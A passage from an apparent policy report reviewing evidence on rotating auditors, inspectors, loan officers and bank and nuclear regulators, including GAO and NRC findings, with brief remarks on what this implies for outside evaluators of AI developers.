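The effect is a for a company that changes only its audit partner and a + b for one that changes its audit firm, so the coefficient b is the additional effect of changing the firm. Two of the three measures were of abnormal accruals. The third was the gap between the actual change in customers' unpaid bills and the change that sales growth would predict. A lower value on any of the three suggests less manipulation.

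A new partner reduced the first accruals measure by 36% of its average and the other two measures by 26%. A new firm added no improvement on any of them, and on the first measure it cancelled a statistically significant part of the gain from replacing the partner. Share prices also tracked reported profits more closely after a change of partner, while a change of firm weakened the link by about as much. This last result disappeared when Horton and colleagues compared only the year of the change with the year before it, but the improvement in the accounts remained.

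Horton and colleagues also studied Italy before 2006, when it had no separate partner limit. They found no relation between audit quality and 63 compulsory changes of audit firm from 1993 to 2004.

This result can be reconciled with the evidence from audit reports, where new firms changed a lot and new partners changed little, because a firm can examine different issues and still approve much the same accounts. If that is what happens, the fresh look seen in European audit reports may not be worth much. But the Italian sample is small, and accruals are a crude measure that could miss a real improvement.

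Horton and colleagues offer two explanations for their results, with opposite implications for policy. One is that a new firm's ignorance of the client offsets the benefit of its new partner, in which case firm rotation only adds cost. The other is that partner rotation works in Italy only because firms must rotate too. Italian partners know that a competitor will eventually read the files and may demand corrections, so both the outgoing partner and the colleague who takes over have reason to be strict. If the second explanation is right, abolishing firm rotation would also remove the gain from changing partners.

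In the United States, where the firm can stay indefinitely, Gipper and colleagues found no improvement after partner changes, which fits the second explanation. But Lennox and colleagues did find gains from partner rotation in China, where the law requires firm rotation only at financial institutions and state-owned enterprises. So the threat of a competitor is probably not the only thing that makes partner rotation work. A proper test of the explanation would need a period in which Italy rotated partners but not firms, and there has not been one.

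### Errors in a new firm's first years

The usual objection to firm rotation is that new auditors miss things. Cameran and colleagues found that Italian accounts were less cautious in an audit firm's first three years with a client than in the following six, even though new firms worked significantly more hours. In the United States, Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) found more audit failures in the early years of an audit relationship, but those switches were voluntary, so some of the clients were probably already in trouble.

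If audits are weaker in a firm's first three years with a client, a shorter limit means a larger share of audits are weaker. Those years account for a third of all audits under a nine-year limit and 15% under the EU's extended limit of 20 years.

Inexperience is only one possible explanation for the Italian pattern. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that auditors became more cautious in the last three years before a compulsory exit. This could be due to long experience, or to knowing that a competitor was about to take over. Horton and colleagues point out that the two explanations cannot be separated using the data. If auditors became more cautious because a competitor was coming, early audits look weak partly because late ones are unusually strict.

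New firms don't always do worse, either. Friedrich and colleagues (2023) found lower accruals in first-year audits of smaller listed companies in Germany after the EU reform. They suggest that firms had a reason to work carefully because so many other clients were about to come up for tender. That incentive would weaken once the first wave of switches was over. EU law also requires the old firm to give the new one access to all relevant information about the company. This should reduce early mistakes, but the new firm may also adopt the old firm's assumptions.

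### Partners whose term ends early

In Italy, an audit firm may stay with a company for nine years and a partner for seven, so if the first partner serves a full term, the second has only two years before the firm must leave. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* that audit quality was lower at companies whose partner had a shorter term ahead.

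They had predicted this. A partner on a two-year term has less time to benefit from learning about the client and so less reason to make the effort. The previous partner also knew some things that are hard to write down and do not get passed on. Finally, they argue that a successor does too little to monitor the work of a partner on a short term.

This last point fits poorly with the idea that an outgoing auditor becomes stricter because a competitor is about to take over, and with the finding by Cameran and colleagues that auditors grow more cautious before they leave. But that finding comes from the years before Italy limited partners' terms, when the same partner could stay for all nine years. A partner who had been there throughout would have the knowledge and the motive to tidy up, while one who arrived in year eight might lack the knowledge.

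Another possible explanation is that audit firms give the last two years to a less able partner and send their best people to clients they can keep. The short term would then be a sign of the problem rather than its cause. Winn (2021) found in an experiment that outgoing partners put in less effort before a rotation, but that the effect was weaker under stricter enforcement. This suggests that outside inspection could prevent some of the damage.

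The EU rules can produce the same mismatch, since a firm can stay for ten years and a partner for seven. If the first partner serves the full seven years, the second has only three. Two partners serving five years each would avoid this, although neither would stay as long as the law allows. An AI developer that hired outside evaluators under a fixed contract would have to watch for the same problem, because an evaluator who joined in the contract's final year would have little reason to learn how the developer's systems work.

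### Tenders, fees and the Big Four

Firm rotation also has direct costs for companies, which have to run a tender, brief several bidders and then spend staff time teaching the winner about the business. But competition can lower the fee. According to the European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), by Milieu, CEPS and Europe Economics, costs fell at most companies that had not previously held regular tenders. A low fee is a worry if the firm makes up for it by doing less work, though Cho and colleagues (2021) found that underbidding did not harm later audits.

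More than half of the audits covered moved to a new firm or a new individual auditor between 2016 and 2020. The European Commission study concludes that the reform made auditors more independent. It reports that audit committee members thought rotation had improved independence and quality, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. These opinions are useful but not neutral, because both groups were judging their own arrangements.

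Rotation largely failed to open the market to smaller audit firms as hoped. Companies often invited these firms to bid, but the larger and more complex the company, the less likely they were to take part or to win, and the Big Four kept a high share. In Federsel's sample of 1,542 companies, 398 of the 555 changes of firm were from one Big Four firm to another. Another 77 were from a Big Four firm to a smaller one and 37 were in the opposite direction, a net gain of 40 audits for smaller firms.

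That gain might have happened without the reform. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (2026) uses three comparison groups that the 2016 change did not affect: companies that are not publicly held, those in the United States, and those in Italy, where the rule was already in force. It concludes that any reduction in concentration was "limited or absent". This is stronger evidence than the earlier research, which was uniformly pessimistic but, as Florio notes, came entirely from places without mandatory firm rotation.

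One likely reason is that frequent tenders favour firms that can afford to keep bidding. Another is that EU law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. A multinational that considers only the Big Four has three candidates when its auditor's term ends. If one of those runs its tax planning and another designed its accounting software, the company may have to end a contract well in advance to have more than one eligible candidate.

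## Inspectors who return to the same site and loan officers who expect a successor

Inspectors and loan officers record their own judgment of each site or borrower, which researchers can compare with another reviewer's judgment or with what happened later. These records are better evidence of how strict a reviewer was than a company's published accounts, which reflect the auditor's strictness only indirectly.

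Three studies, of medical device plants, restaurants and a bank, are relevant to the two benefits of rotation that Lennox and colleagues looked for in Chinese audits. The newcomer effect is the fresh look that a new reviewer brings. The anticipation effect is the extra care that an outgoing reviewer takes because a successor will soon see her work. Rotation can produce either effect without the other.

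### Repeat visits to medical device plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends investigators to factories that make medical devices. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) tested how well an investigator's verdict on a plant predicts later product recalls. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years, according to DOTmed (2017), a trade site that carried the press release.

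Earlier research measured inspectors' complacency by counting the violations they recorded. Ball, quoted in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, objects that a falling count may mean only that the plant has improved. Recalls are harder to manipulate and happen after the investigator has left.

Ball and colleagues used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates the risk of a recall at any given moment (the hazard) and how much each characteristic of the plant or inspection multiplies that risk. Their version allows the same plant to have several recalls.

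In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), Ball said that an investigator's verdict predicted recalls well on a first inspection of a plant, but much less well on repeat visits by the same person. The plant's risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the verdict. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* gives this increase as 21% at an investigator's second inspection and 57% after the third.

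Both findings could arise because returning investigators notice less. Plants with a clean verdict would then have more undetected problems, making them riskier than plants with the same verdict were before. Siemsen suggested another cause, that plants relax their standards once their managers know the investigator. Recall data alone can't distinguish the two causes, but a new investigator might correct both.

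The increase relates to site experience, the number of times an investigator has inspected the same plant. General experience comes from all of an investigator's inspections, through which they learn what a failing factory looks like. When the FDA moves investigators between plants, it loses their site experience but keeps their general experience, so it loses much less than it would by replacing veterans with beginners.

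Most of the evidence on repeat visits is about second visits. The online appendix by Ball and colleagues lists 3,197 first visits, 1,285 second visits and 285 later ones, so the 57% figure rests on at most 6% of the inspections. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random. A plant with a poor record probably gets more inspections, so the same investigator has more chances to return, and such a plant would have more recalls anyway. Statistical controls can reduce this problem without removing it. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, because manufacturers start most of them, and a company that looks hard for defects may recall more products than a careless one.

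According to the press release, rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, which seems high. If the 21% applies to second visits and the 57% to later ones, the average excess risk across all 4,767 visits is about 9%, and ending repeat visits would prevent about 8% of recalls. The 20% estimate could still be right if repeat visits are concentrated at plants with many recalls, but that would also make it more likely that those plants were worse to begin with.

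### A fresh eye or a stricter person

When a new inspector finds more problems than the last one, she may be paying closer attention or may be stricter. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, used data on Florida restaurant inspections to separate these explanations. After allowing for differences between inspectors, they found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on the second visit.

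As an invented example of this adjustment, suppose inspector A averages 10 violations on first visits and inspector B averages 12. At one restaurant, A records 9 violations on her second visit, then B takes over and records 12, an increase of a third. Because B records 20% more than A on average, B's 12 violations are equivalent to 10 of A's. B's strictness therefore doesn't explain the remaining increase from 9 to 10, or about 11%. Inspectors have to visit many restaurants for this to work, because otherwise a high count could mean either a strict inspector or a dirty kitchen.

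The comparison also addresses the objection that the restaurant might have improved between the first inspector's visits. A cleaner kitchen would explain why she found fewer violations when she came back, but not why the count rose again when a different inspector came.

Jin and Lee attribute the increase mainly to closer attention on a first visit. Restaurants could also learn what a particular inspector looks for and neglect everything else, so a successor with different habits would find more even if equally attentive. Rotation would help in either case. The comparison would be less reliable if new inspectors tended to arrive when a restaurant's hygiene was already worse, for instance because the state had changed the inspector after complaints. Some of the extra violations may also be trivial, since no later event like a recall confirms that they mattered.

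Reminders can also refresh inspectors' attention without anyone being replaced. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, also by Lee and Jin, found that Florida inspectors who used a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations detected 11% more. This figure and the earlier one for new inspectors come from different comparisons, so they don't show that a reminder can replace a newcomer. A list also covers only problems that somebody has already thought of, so it is more useful for inspecting kitchens than for evaluating AI models, which may have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet described.

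### Loan officers with a leaving date

A loan officer recommends how much to lend to a company and then reports on how likely it is to repay, so bad news about the company also reflects badly on her own judgment. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studies this problem in the Argentine business of a large multinational bank, using records of 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized companies. The figures here are from this working paper; the *Journal of Finance* published a later version in 2010.

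Every month, officers rated each of their companies from 1 (safest) to 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 were compulsory for companies in default or foreclosure, but officers could choose freely between 1, 2 and 3. Bank policy recommended that no officer keep a company for more than three years. An officer who had reached the 34th month with a company had a 58% chance of handing it over in the next three months. Both the officer and the researchers could therefore predict when a handover was likely, and its timing depended on when the officer had taken on the company, not on how the company was doing.

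Most of the companies also borrowed from other banks, whose ratings of them were available from the central bank. Hertzberg and colleagues could therefore test how much an officer's rating added to other lenders' ratings of the same company in the same month.

| When the officer gave the rating | Extra chance of default within a year for a company rated 2 instead of 1 |
|---|---|
| End of the first year | 20 percentage points |
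| End of the second year | 0 |
| End of the third year | 28 percentage points |

By the end of the second year, officers were giving risky companies the safest rating, so a rating of 2 no longer indicated more risk than a rating of 1. In the third year officers downgraded companies, and the ratings became informative again. This happened even when the officer ended up keeping the company, so the prospect of a handover was enough to change the ratings.

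Friendship does not easily explain this, since an officer who liked a client would not stop liking it in month 30. The unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues emphasise does not easily explain it either, because officers became accurate when accuracy began to benefit them, so they had probably known about many of the problems already. A separate computer-generated rating based on the company's financial data predicted defaults equally well throughout, which suggests that officers had not stopped collecting information.

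### Why a successor makes silence risky

Hertzberg and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which officers care only about how skilled the bank thinks they are. Reporting trouble with a loan counts against an officer because she may have made a bad loan, but it also counts in her favour because she spotted the problem. She has a reason to hide the trouble if the quality of the loan is better evidence of her skill than spotting the problem is.

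Invented numbers show how a successor changes her choice. Suppose the bank starts by giving the officer a 50% chance of being skilled. Skilled officers' loans turn out well 70% of the time and unskilled officers' loans 30%. When a loan is in trouble, a skilled officer spots it 65% of the time and an unskilled one 35%. If the officer reports trouble, the bank's new estimate that she is skilled is

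(0.3 × 0.65) ÷ (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 44%

The other estimates follow in the same way, if the bank assumes that officers report whatever they see.

| What happens to a loan in trouble | Bank's estimate that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|
| She reports it | 44% |
| She says nothing, and there is no successor | 52% |
| She says nothing, and a successor reports it | 19% |
| She says nothing, and a successor finds nothing | 59% |

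Without a successor, she does better by staying quiet (52% against 44%). A successor who had no part in the loan loses nothing by reporting trouble and gains credit for finding it. The bank does not know whether the successor is skilled either, so he has a 50% chance of spotting the problem. With a successor coming, silence is worth the average of 19% and 59%, or 39%, so reporting is the better choice.

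The loan officer still has a reason to wait, because the company may recover before anyone notices. Only 44% of companies rated 2 defaulted within two years. The model therefore predicts that officers will hold back bad news in the middle of their term and report it shortly before the handover, earlier than the bank would otherwise have learned of it.

The officers' later careers fit the model. Officers who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies. If the successor made the downgrade instead, the damage to the first officer was two to four times larger according to one passage of the working paper, and four to five times larger according to another. Successors who downgraded a company in their first six months suffered no loss. They seldom needed to make these downgrades, because downgrades were about ten times as common in the six months before the handover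 period as in the six months after it.

If the anticipation effect is strong, newcomers will find little because their predecessors have already disclosed the problems. Counting what newcomers find would then make a rotation rule look ineffective even if it works. The changed lists of audit matters in Europe have the same limitation, since they record only what a new audit firm does after it arrives.

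### How far to trust the bank result

The data contain no handovers under the rule until about the end of 2000, and the main analysis stops in December 2001, when Argentina defaulted on its debt. The officers' third year therefore coincided with a severe economic crisis, which might have made any lender more careful. Comparing each rating with other banks' ratings should remove most of this effect, and the computer's ratings did not become more predictive at the same time, but a calmer period would have been a better test.

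The results also apply only to officers who kept a company for at least 33 months. Officers might keep healthy companies longer, so Hertzberg and colleagues looked at relationships that had lasted at least 21 months, and found no similar improvement at the end of the second year. They could not observe how officers would have behaved without the rule, and they do not claim three years is the best interval.

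Loan officers over 38, the oldest quarter, did not change their ratings as the handover approached, and neither a downgrade nor exposure by a successor clearly hurt their careers. This is probably because they already had established reputations. People who make safety decisions at AI developers tend to be senior, so expecting a successor may affect them less than it affects junior evaluators.

### When a handover makes the work worse

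In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) tested a similar three-year rule at an Indian bank and found the opposite effect. Their data cover more than 43,000 crop loans that 44 officers made at 14 rural branches between 2005 and 2012. Each loan had to be repaid in a single payment after 12 months, so an officer due to leave after about three years knew roughly which loans her successor would have to collect.

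Loans that an officer made from the 27th month onwards were more likely to default than earlier ones, and the gap widened each month. The probability of default was 10% higher for loans from the last six months of the officer's expected term, 18% higher for the last three months and 22% higher for the last month. A loan counted as a default if it missed its due date, as 63% of all loans did, so the measure includes late payments as well as lasting losses.

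Bhowal and colleagues attribute this to the kind of information loan officers had about borrowers. The Argentine companies had accounts and loan documents that a successor could check. The Indian farmers had neither tax returns nor financial records, so the officer's decision depended mostly on her impression of the borrower. If a loan went bad after the handover, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower badly or the second had failed to follow up, so both could do less work with little risk of being blamed.

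The strongest support for this explanation comes from officers who stayed longer than they expected. Loans they had expected to hand over did worse even though no new officer took them on, so neither a lost relationship nor a successor's inexperience can account for the result. Among loans that did change hands, defaults were also higher when the outgoing officer had completed her term than when the bank had moved her early, perhaps because completing her term gave her time to plan. Bhowal and colleagues treat this second result as only suggestive because they don't know why the early moves happened.

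Officers near the end of their term were less likely to lend to people with a previous default, which was on file where a successor could check it. The handover thus made officers more careful about recorded information but less careful about the rest.

Differences in pay and promotion could also explain why the two banks got different results. The Argentine officers received discretionary bonuses, and their portfolios shrank after bad news, whereas the Indian bank promoted officers mostly on years of service. Even with good records, officers have little reason to worry about what a successor will find if it would barely affect their pay or career.

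### What each effect needs

A new reviewer can be as attentive when she arrives without warning as when her start date is known in advance, but she needs enough general skill to recognise a problem. Good records also help, but they can pass on her predecessor's assumptions, as shadowing can, so she should inspect first and then compare her findings with the old file.

The anticipation effect depends much more on records. Each judgment must be recorded with the reviewer's name and enough evidence for a successor to check it, and someone with power over the reviewers' careers must read both reports. The consequences of admitting a problem must also be milder than those of having a successor expose it. The Argentine bank met this last condition unintentionally, since it had no explicit reward for accurate ratings. A developer could meet it deliberately by treating a late admission much more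 leniently than a concealed problem.

Outgoing reviewers must also expect the handover, but knowing the precise date lets them postpone bad news until their last few months, as in Argentina, or neglect work whose results will appear after they leave, as in India. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest choosing at random whom to rotate, because the threat of rotation changed the behaviour of officers who were never replaced. A small chance of a handover every month would spread the pressure over the whole term and require fewer changes of staff, though nobody in these studies tried it.

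Without a later outcome, such as a product recall or a loan default, an organisation cannot easily tell whether a newcomer's extra findings are real problems or whether an incumbent's late reports are accurate. AI developers have some equivalents, such as incidents after a model's release or a dangerous ability that outside testers discover later, but the most serious harms may be too rare to provide a useful record. The alternative is to have a second evaluator repeat the work. Saved test scripts and model outputs make that possible for a measured score. If an evaluator had the impression that a model's strange answers were harmless, a successor can check this only if the evaluator recorded which answers she dismissed and why.

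## Resident examiners in banks and resident inspectors in nuclear plants

Resident examiners at large banks and resident inspectors at nuclear plants may work at the same site for years, whereas an FDA investigator visits a factory, reports on it and leaves. Residents have more chance than visitors to learn how a place works and to become friends with the people who run it. US regulators limit how long some residents may stay, but in 2025 the nuclear regulator relaxed its limit because it was struggling to fill the posts.

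### How resident examination works

Three federal agencies supervise US banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that belong to its system, and companies that own banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks whose deposits it insures. By law, each agency must examine its banks on site at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for some smaller ones.

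According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a team normally examines a small bank in a single visit but examines a large bank all year. The OCC assigns each large bank a core team that works either inside the bank or from the OCC's offices. As of March 2024, the FDIC used its version, the continuous examination process, for 55 banks and single visits for another 2,853. During the year, a large bank's team carries out "target examinations" of one or two activities at a time and writes to the bank about any problems the bank must fix. At the end of the cycle, the bank receives a full report.

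A bank that ignores these letters can face legal action. GAO describes a small bank where OCC examiners raised several concerns about weak risk management. About three months later, they examined the bank's financial technology business, found two violations of laws and regulations, and required a corrective plan. The bank did not follow the plan and kept expanding the business, so the OCC took formal enforcement action. Formal actions include fines and orders to stop a practice. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but bank examiners work for an agency that can use these powers.

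A bank also cannot dismiss its examiner the way a company can dismiss its auditor. This removes most of the self-interest threat that makes evidence about auditors hard to interpret. The main remaining self-interest is the hope of a later job at the bank, which is why the law bars senior examiners from taking one for a year after they leave the agency. If long tenure makes bank examiners lenient, familiarity is therefore a more likely cause than it is for auditors.

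### Who has to rotate

All three agencies rotate the examiner in charge of a large bank, or someone in a similar role.

| Agency | Role | Limit at one bank |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | Examiner in charge of a large bank | 5 years |
| Federal Reserve | Main contact for a large or foreign bank | Generally 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiner in charge of a large bank | 5 years |
| FDIC | Examiner in charge of a small bank | 2 examinations in a row |
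| FDIC | Case manager | None |

The OCC says it rotates examiners for objectivity, cross training and growth in expertise. Rotation can also add to what examiners know, because they see how different banks handle the same risks.

The FDIC's case managers work in its regional offices. Each is the main point of contact for several banks and coordinates all communication with them. Case managers also review examiners' reports, make sure the plan for supervising each bank is appropriate and develop programmes to correct its weaknesses. The FDIC requires rotation for staff who have lead responsibility for examining a bank, deal routinely with its officers and are present on site. It does not apply this rule to case managers because they visit their banks only for occasional meetings.

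GAO examined these arrangements after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, and the FDIC, which supervised Signature, had identified numerous concerns as early as 2018 but had taken no enforcement action. Because the weakness was in how the agencies responded to problems they had found, GAO looked at who decides whether to act on a finding. At the FDIC, case managers have a large part in that decision. GAO argued that a case manager who stays with one bank for a long time may develop close relationships with its managers, and recommended that the FDIC consider a rotation requirement.

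### The FDIC's reply

The FDIC disagreed. It said that case managers are a separate safeguard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry's interests at the public's expense. It also said that GAO had overlooked other controls, and that it was unclear which OCC and Federal Reserve staff GAO was comparing with case managers, since neither agency has a similar post. It noted that case managers do not have to be on site.

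GAO replied that its earlier work had treated case managers as a check on examiners who might be captured, but it now had evidence that case managers and more senior officials could be captured too. It did accept that rotating every case manager could be burdensome, and narrowed its recommendation to the large banks under continuous examination.

The FDIC's argument about presence is weaker than it looks. A case manager who speaks to the same executives for eight years can come to trust and like them without working on site, and she also has her own past decisions to defend. Being on site probably matters more for whether examiners come to share the bank's assumptions than for whether they trust its executives.

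The argument about lines of defence is stronger. The examiner in charge leaves after five years, and a case manager who stays can tell the successor what the bank promised and failed to do. If both left together, the FDIC would lose much of that memory. It could avoid this by changing the case manager two or three years after the examiner.

GAO repeated its call for rotation in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter dated 8 June to the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill. Rotation was one of three recommendations that GAO still ranked as priorities for the FDIC.

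### What GAO showed and what it inferred

GAO found that the FDIC has no rotation rule for case managers. It did not measure whether long-serving case managers are more lenient than new ones, or whether banks are safer when their regulator rotates its staff.

GAO's most direct evidence comes from interviews with 109 examiners from the three agencies. Examiners who worked on two of the four FDIC banks GAO chose said managers had substantially changed or deleted findings without consulting them. One examiner in charge learned that findings had been deleted only on seeing the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners who worked on two banks also described biased behaviour by case managers, including possibly inappropriate informal meetings with banks.

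These accounts are worrying, but they don't show that familiarity was the cause. GAO does not say how long the managers in question had dealt with the banks. A manager in his first year could also delete a finding, perhaps because he thought it was wrong or wanted to avoid a dispute. In one case managers added a violation without explanation or supporting evidence, which is the opposite of leniency.

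GAO deliberately included failed banks and banks with long-unresolved problems in its sample, and it says that the results do not generalise. The FDIC objected that some findings seemed to rest on interviews alone. GAO had promised the examiners anonymity, partly because some feared retaliation, so it did not give FDIC managers the details of what the examiners had said.

The rest of GAO's case comes from control standards, under which federal agencies are supposed to identify risks and design controls against them. The FDIC had listed regulatory capture as a risk in 2019, and GAO had earlier identified rotation as one way to reduce it. This is a reasonable case for a precaution, particularly as the other two agencies manage to rotate people in comparable roles, but it gives no indication of how large the benefit would be.

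Some of GAO's data could be the start of a better test. GAO analysed how long banks took to resolve more than 17,000 concerns that the three agencies had raised since 2018. The FDIC, which doesn't rotate its case managers, closed an estimated 80% of concerns at its large banks within two years, compared with 72% at both the OCC and the Federal Reserve. This could mean that the FDIC's banks fixed problems promptly or that the FDIC was easily satisfied. The other agencies' figures also include small banks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. A more useful comparison would follow the same bank from a case manager's early years to the later ones, as Gipper and colleagues did with audit partners.

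Silicon Valley Bank's failure is also a reason for caution about what rotation can achieve. The Federal Reserve rotates its main contacts at banks with more than $100 billion in assets, yet it started an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank only in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The rotation rule had little time to work, because the bank grew past $100 billion only after 2018. But the delay evidently had other causes, and GAO thinks one may have been the Federal Reserve's lack of enforceable standards for how banks govern themselves and manage risk.

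### Meetings that keep the expert in the room

GAO's second recommendation addresses the altered findings more directly. The OCC and the Federal Reserve hold "vetting" meetings, where managers, examiners and specialists discuss the findings at a large bank before finalizing them. The FDIC required managers to consult the examiner in charge about significant changes, but not the rest of the team or other specialists.

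Unlike rotation, vetting doesn't require anyone to leave. A manager who wants to drop a finding must explain why to the people who wrote it, some of whom have less contact with the bank's executives than the manager does. The OCC also requires its large-bank examiners to record why a proposed concern did not appear in the final letter. As at the Argentine bank, someone else can then check the decision and see who made it. OCC examiners told GAO that they knew of no case of their office disagreeing with their findings or telling them to change a recommendation, although people who get on well with their managers might say the same.

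If everyone at a meeting has dealt with the bank for years, they may share the same blind spots. Junior examiners must also feel able to disagree, which is doubtful in an agency where some examiners told GAO they feared retaliation. The meetings also take time. At one large bank that GAO studied, the Federal Reserve sent 89 of 160 letters and reports within the expected period, and the rest were typically about four weeks late. Officials gave several reasons for delays, including new issues that came up during vetting.

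The FDIC generally agreed with this recommendation, and GAO reported in June 2026 that the FDIC had implemented it. The FDIC has therefore adopted the remedy that keeps its experienced staff in place rather than the one that moves them.

### Rotation with a fifth fewer staff

The FDIC's workforce fell by about 20% in 2025, from more than 6,300 employees to just over 5,000. American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026) attributes the fall to buyouts, early retirements and attrition related to the federal workforce cuts. The division that deals with the most complex banks lost more than a fifth of its staff. The FDIC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, warned that keeping specialised examiners had become harder.

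Under a five-year limit, only about 11 of the 55 banks would get a new case manager each year, and that number is likely to fall because the FDIC plans to shrink the continuous examination programme. Finding suitable people would be difficult because a new case manager must already understand complex banks, and most people who do are busy with other ones. Two case managers could swap banks without new hiring, but both would then be learning a new bank at the same time.

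Departures on this scale also bring in newcomers without any rotation rule. When a case manager takes a buyout, her successor may bring a fresh look. But there may be no time for a proper handover, and if she did not expect a successor, the prospect of one could not have made her more careful. The FDIC would then lose her knowledge and get only part of the benefit of rotation.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

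The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear plants, stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. The NRC's *Benchmarking*, a staff comparison with other agencies, puts the total at 119 resident inspectors in 57 places, about 4% of the agency's workforce. Residents check the operator's work on site and respond to events. Under NRC policy, a plant should not go more than ten consecutive working days without an inspector. Inspectors from the NRC's regional offices also visit to carry out broader inspections.

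From 1997 to September 2025, a resident inspector could stay at one nuclear plant for at most seven years, a limit meant to protect objectivity. In 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued guidance that allowed exceptions, some for efficiency, while another manual still contained the strict limit. After investigating, the agency's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) reported to Congress that the inconsistency could damage perceptions of the NRC's integrity and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest (NRC OIG, 2025). The NRC resolved the inconsistency by deleting the strict limit and keeping the guidance that allowed exceptions.

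In September 2025 the commissioners went further and raised the general limit to ten years, with exceptions still possible. The commission's secretary, Carrie Safford, recorded the reason in *Staff Requirements* (2025) as "the continued difficulty in staffing resident inspector program positions". In June 2026 the agency made the same change for residents at nuclear fuel facilities and added guidance on their objectivity (NRC, *Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-028*, 2026).

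Staffing was difficult partly because residents have to live near their plants, so the seven-year limit forced them to move at least that often. Christopher Hanson, then a commissioner, made this point when explaining his vote for the change in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025). The commissioners also widened the pool of applicants and let residents telework full-time for up to three years after a tour, so that fewer would have to relocate. An evaluator who rotated between two AI developers in the same city would not have to move, although the shortage of qualified people would remain.

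The longer limit may not help staffing much. If all 119 residents served full terms, a seven-year limit would mean 17 moves a year and a ten-year limit about 12. The difference would be smaller in practice, because some residents leave before reaching either limit. The longer limit may help more by making the job appeal to people who want their children to finish school in one place.

### Whether other agencies worry about objectivity

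The NRC's staff looked at five other organisations that post people to fixed sites and concluded that none was concerned about objectivity. The closest comparison in *Benchmarking* is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons sites and posts two residents at each of five. It used to recommend tours of three to five years but did not strictly enforce them. In 2022 it dropped the limit because it decided that keeping posts filled mattered more than any risk to objectivity.

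This is less reassuring than it sounds because the agencies included no bank regulators. The others were the State Department, the Department of Energy, the Department of Agriculture and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service. Bank regulators also assign staff to particular companies for years, and the OCC gives objectivity as a reason for its five-year limit.

The same comparison gives some reason to doubt that tour limits cause most of the staffing problems. The Department of Energy sets no limit, and most of its site representatives stay at one facility for their whole career, but it has had to hire contractors because it could not fill all the posts. The safety board still has to advertise some posts several times, and it has lost residents who took other jobs at the end of a tour, usually because they did not want to move back to Washington.

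### How anyone would notice a lenient resident

The NRC's staff told the commissioners that existing safeguards were enough to detect any loss of objectivity during longer tours. One obvious safeguard is having two residents who can check each other. If their tours are staggered, one of them will always have arrived more recently. Inspectors from the regional office are even less likely to share a resident's habits.

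But the NRC is also cutting back regional visits. American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) reports that under changes adopted in March 2026, plants will keep at least two residents, which should reduce the need for visits by regional inspectors. The NRC staff had estimated that its proposals would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The agency will therefore rely more on residents just as it allows them to stay longer. The cuts may be justified, since the staff reviewed what each type of inspection had found and how much it mattered for safety, but fewer visitors will be able to notice what a resident has missed.

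The NRC also measures residents' objectivity each year, based on the diversity of their experience. In Aird (2026), *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, the measure was red, the worst rating. The staff attributed this to the government shutdown late in the year and expected the measure to recover in 2026. Seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, still an improvement on earlier years. The ten-year limit can hardly explain the improvement, since the limit came only in September.

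The commissioners asked for a later assessment of how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not of whether residents report fewer problems in their eighth, ninth and tenth years. Most of the harm from familiarity may occur much earlier. Ball and colleagues found that an FDA investigator's verdict became less informative on the second visit to a plant, and a resident inspector spends far more time on site than two visits allow. If the bias builds up as quickly at reactors, the three extra years will do little additional harm, but the old seven-year limit was also too long to prevent much.

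The NRC could test this at a few plants, without moving anyone, by having residents and regional inspectors examine the same equipment separately and then comparing what they found. Counting each resident's findings over time would not settle the question, because the March 2026 changes also raised the threshold for what inspectors report, and the NRC expects fewer findings of very low safety significance as a result.

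## Waiting periods for people who move between a watchdog and the organisations it watches

Rotation rules and tour limits set when a reviewer must leave an organisation, but they do not restrict where she works next. An auditor can hand over a client and then take a job there, and a regulator can recruit from the industry it oversees. Cooling-off periods restrict such moves, usually for one or two years. Researchers have studied the moves far more often than the restrictions, so there is better evidence on whether the hope of a job biases reviewers than on whether waiting periods help.

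### What the main rules forbid

| Rule | Whom it covers | Length | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 206 | Audit team members who become the client's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accountant | One year before the audit begins | Jobs at the client outside financial reporting |
| US law on bank examiners | Senior examiners who join a bank they examined | One year | Immediate moves by junior examiners, or to an unconnected bank |
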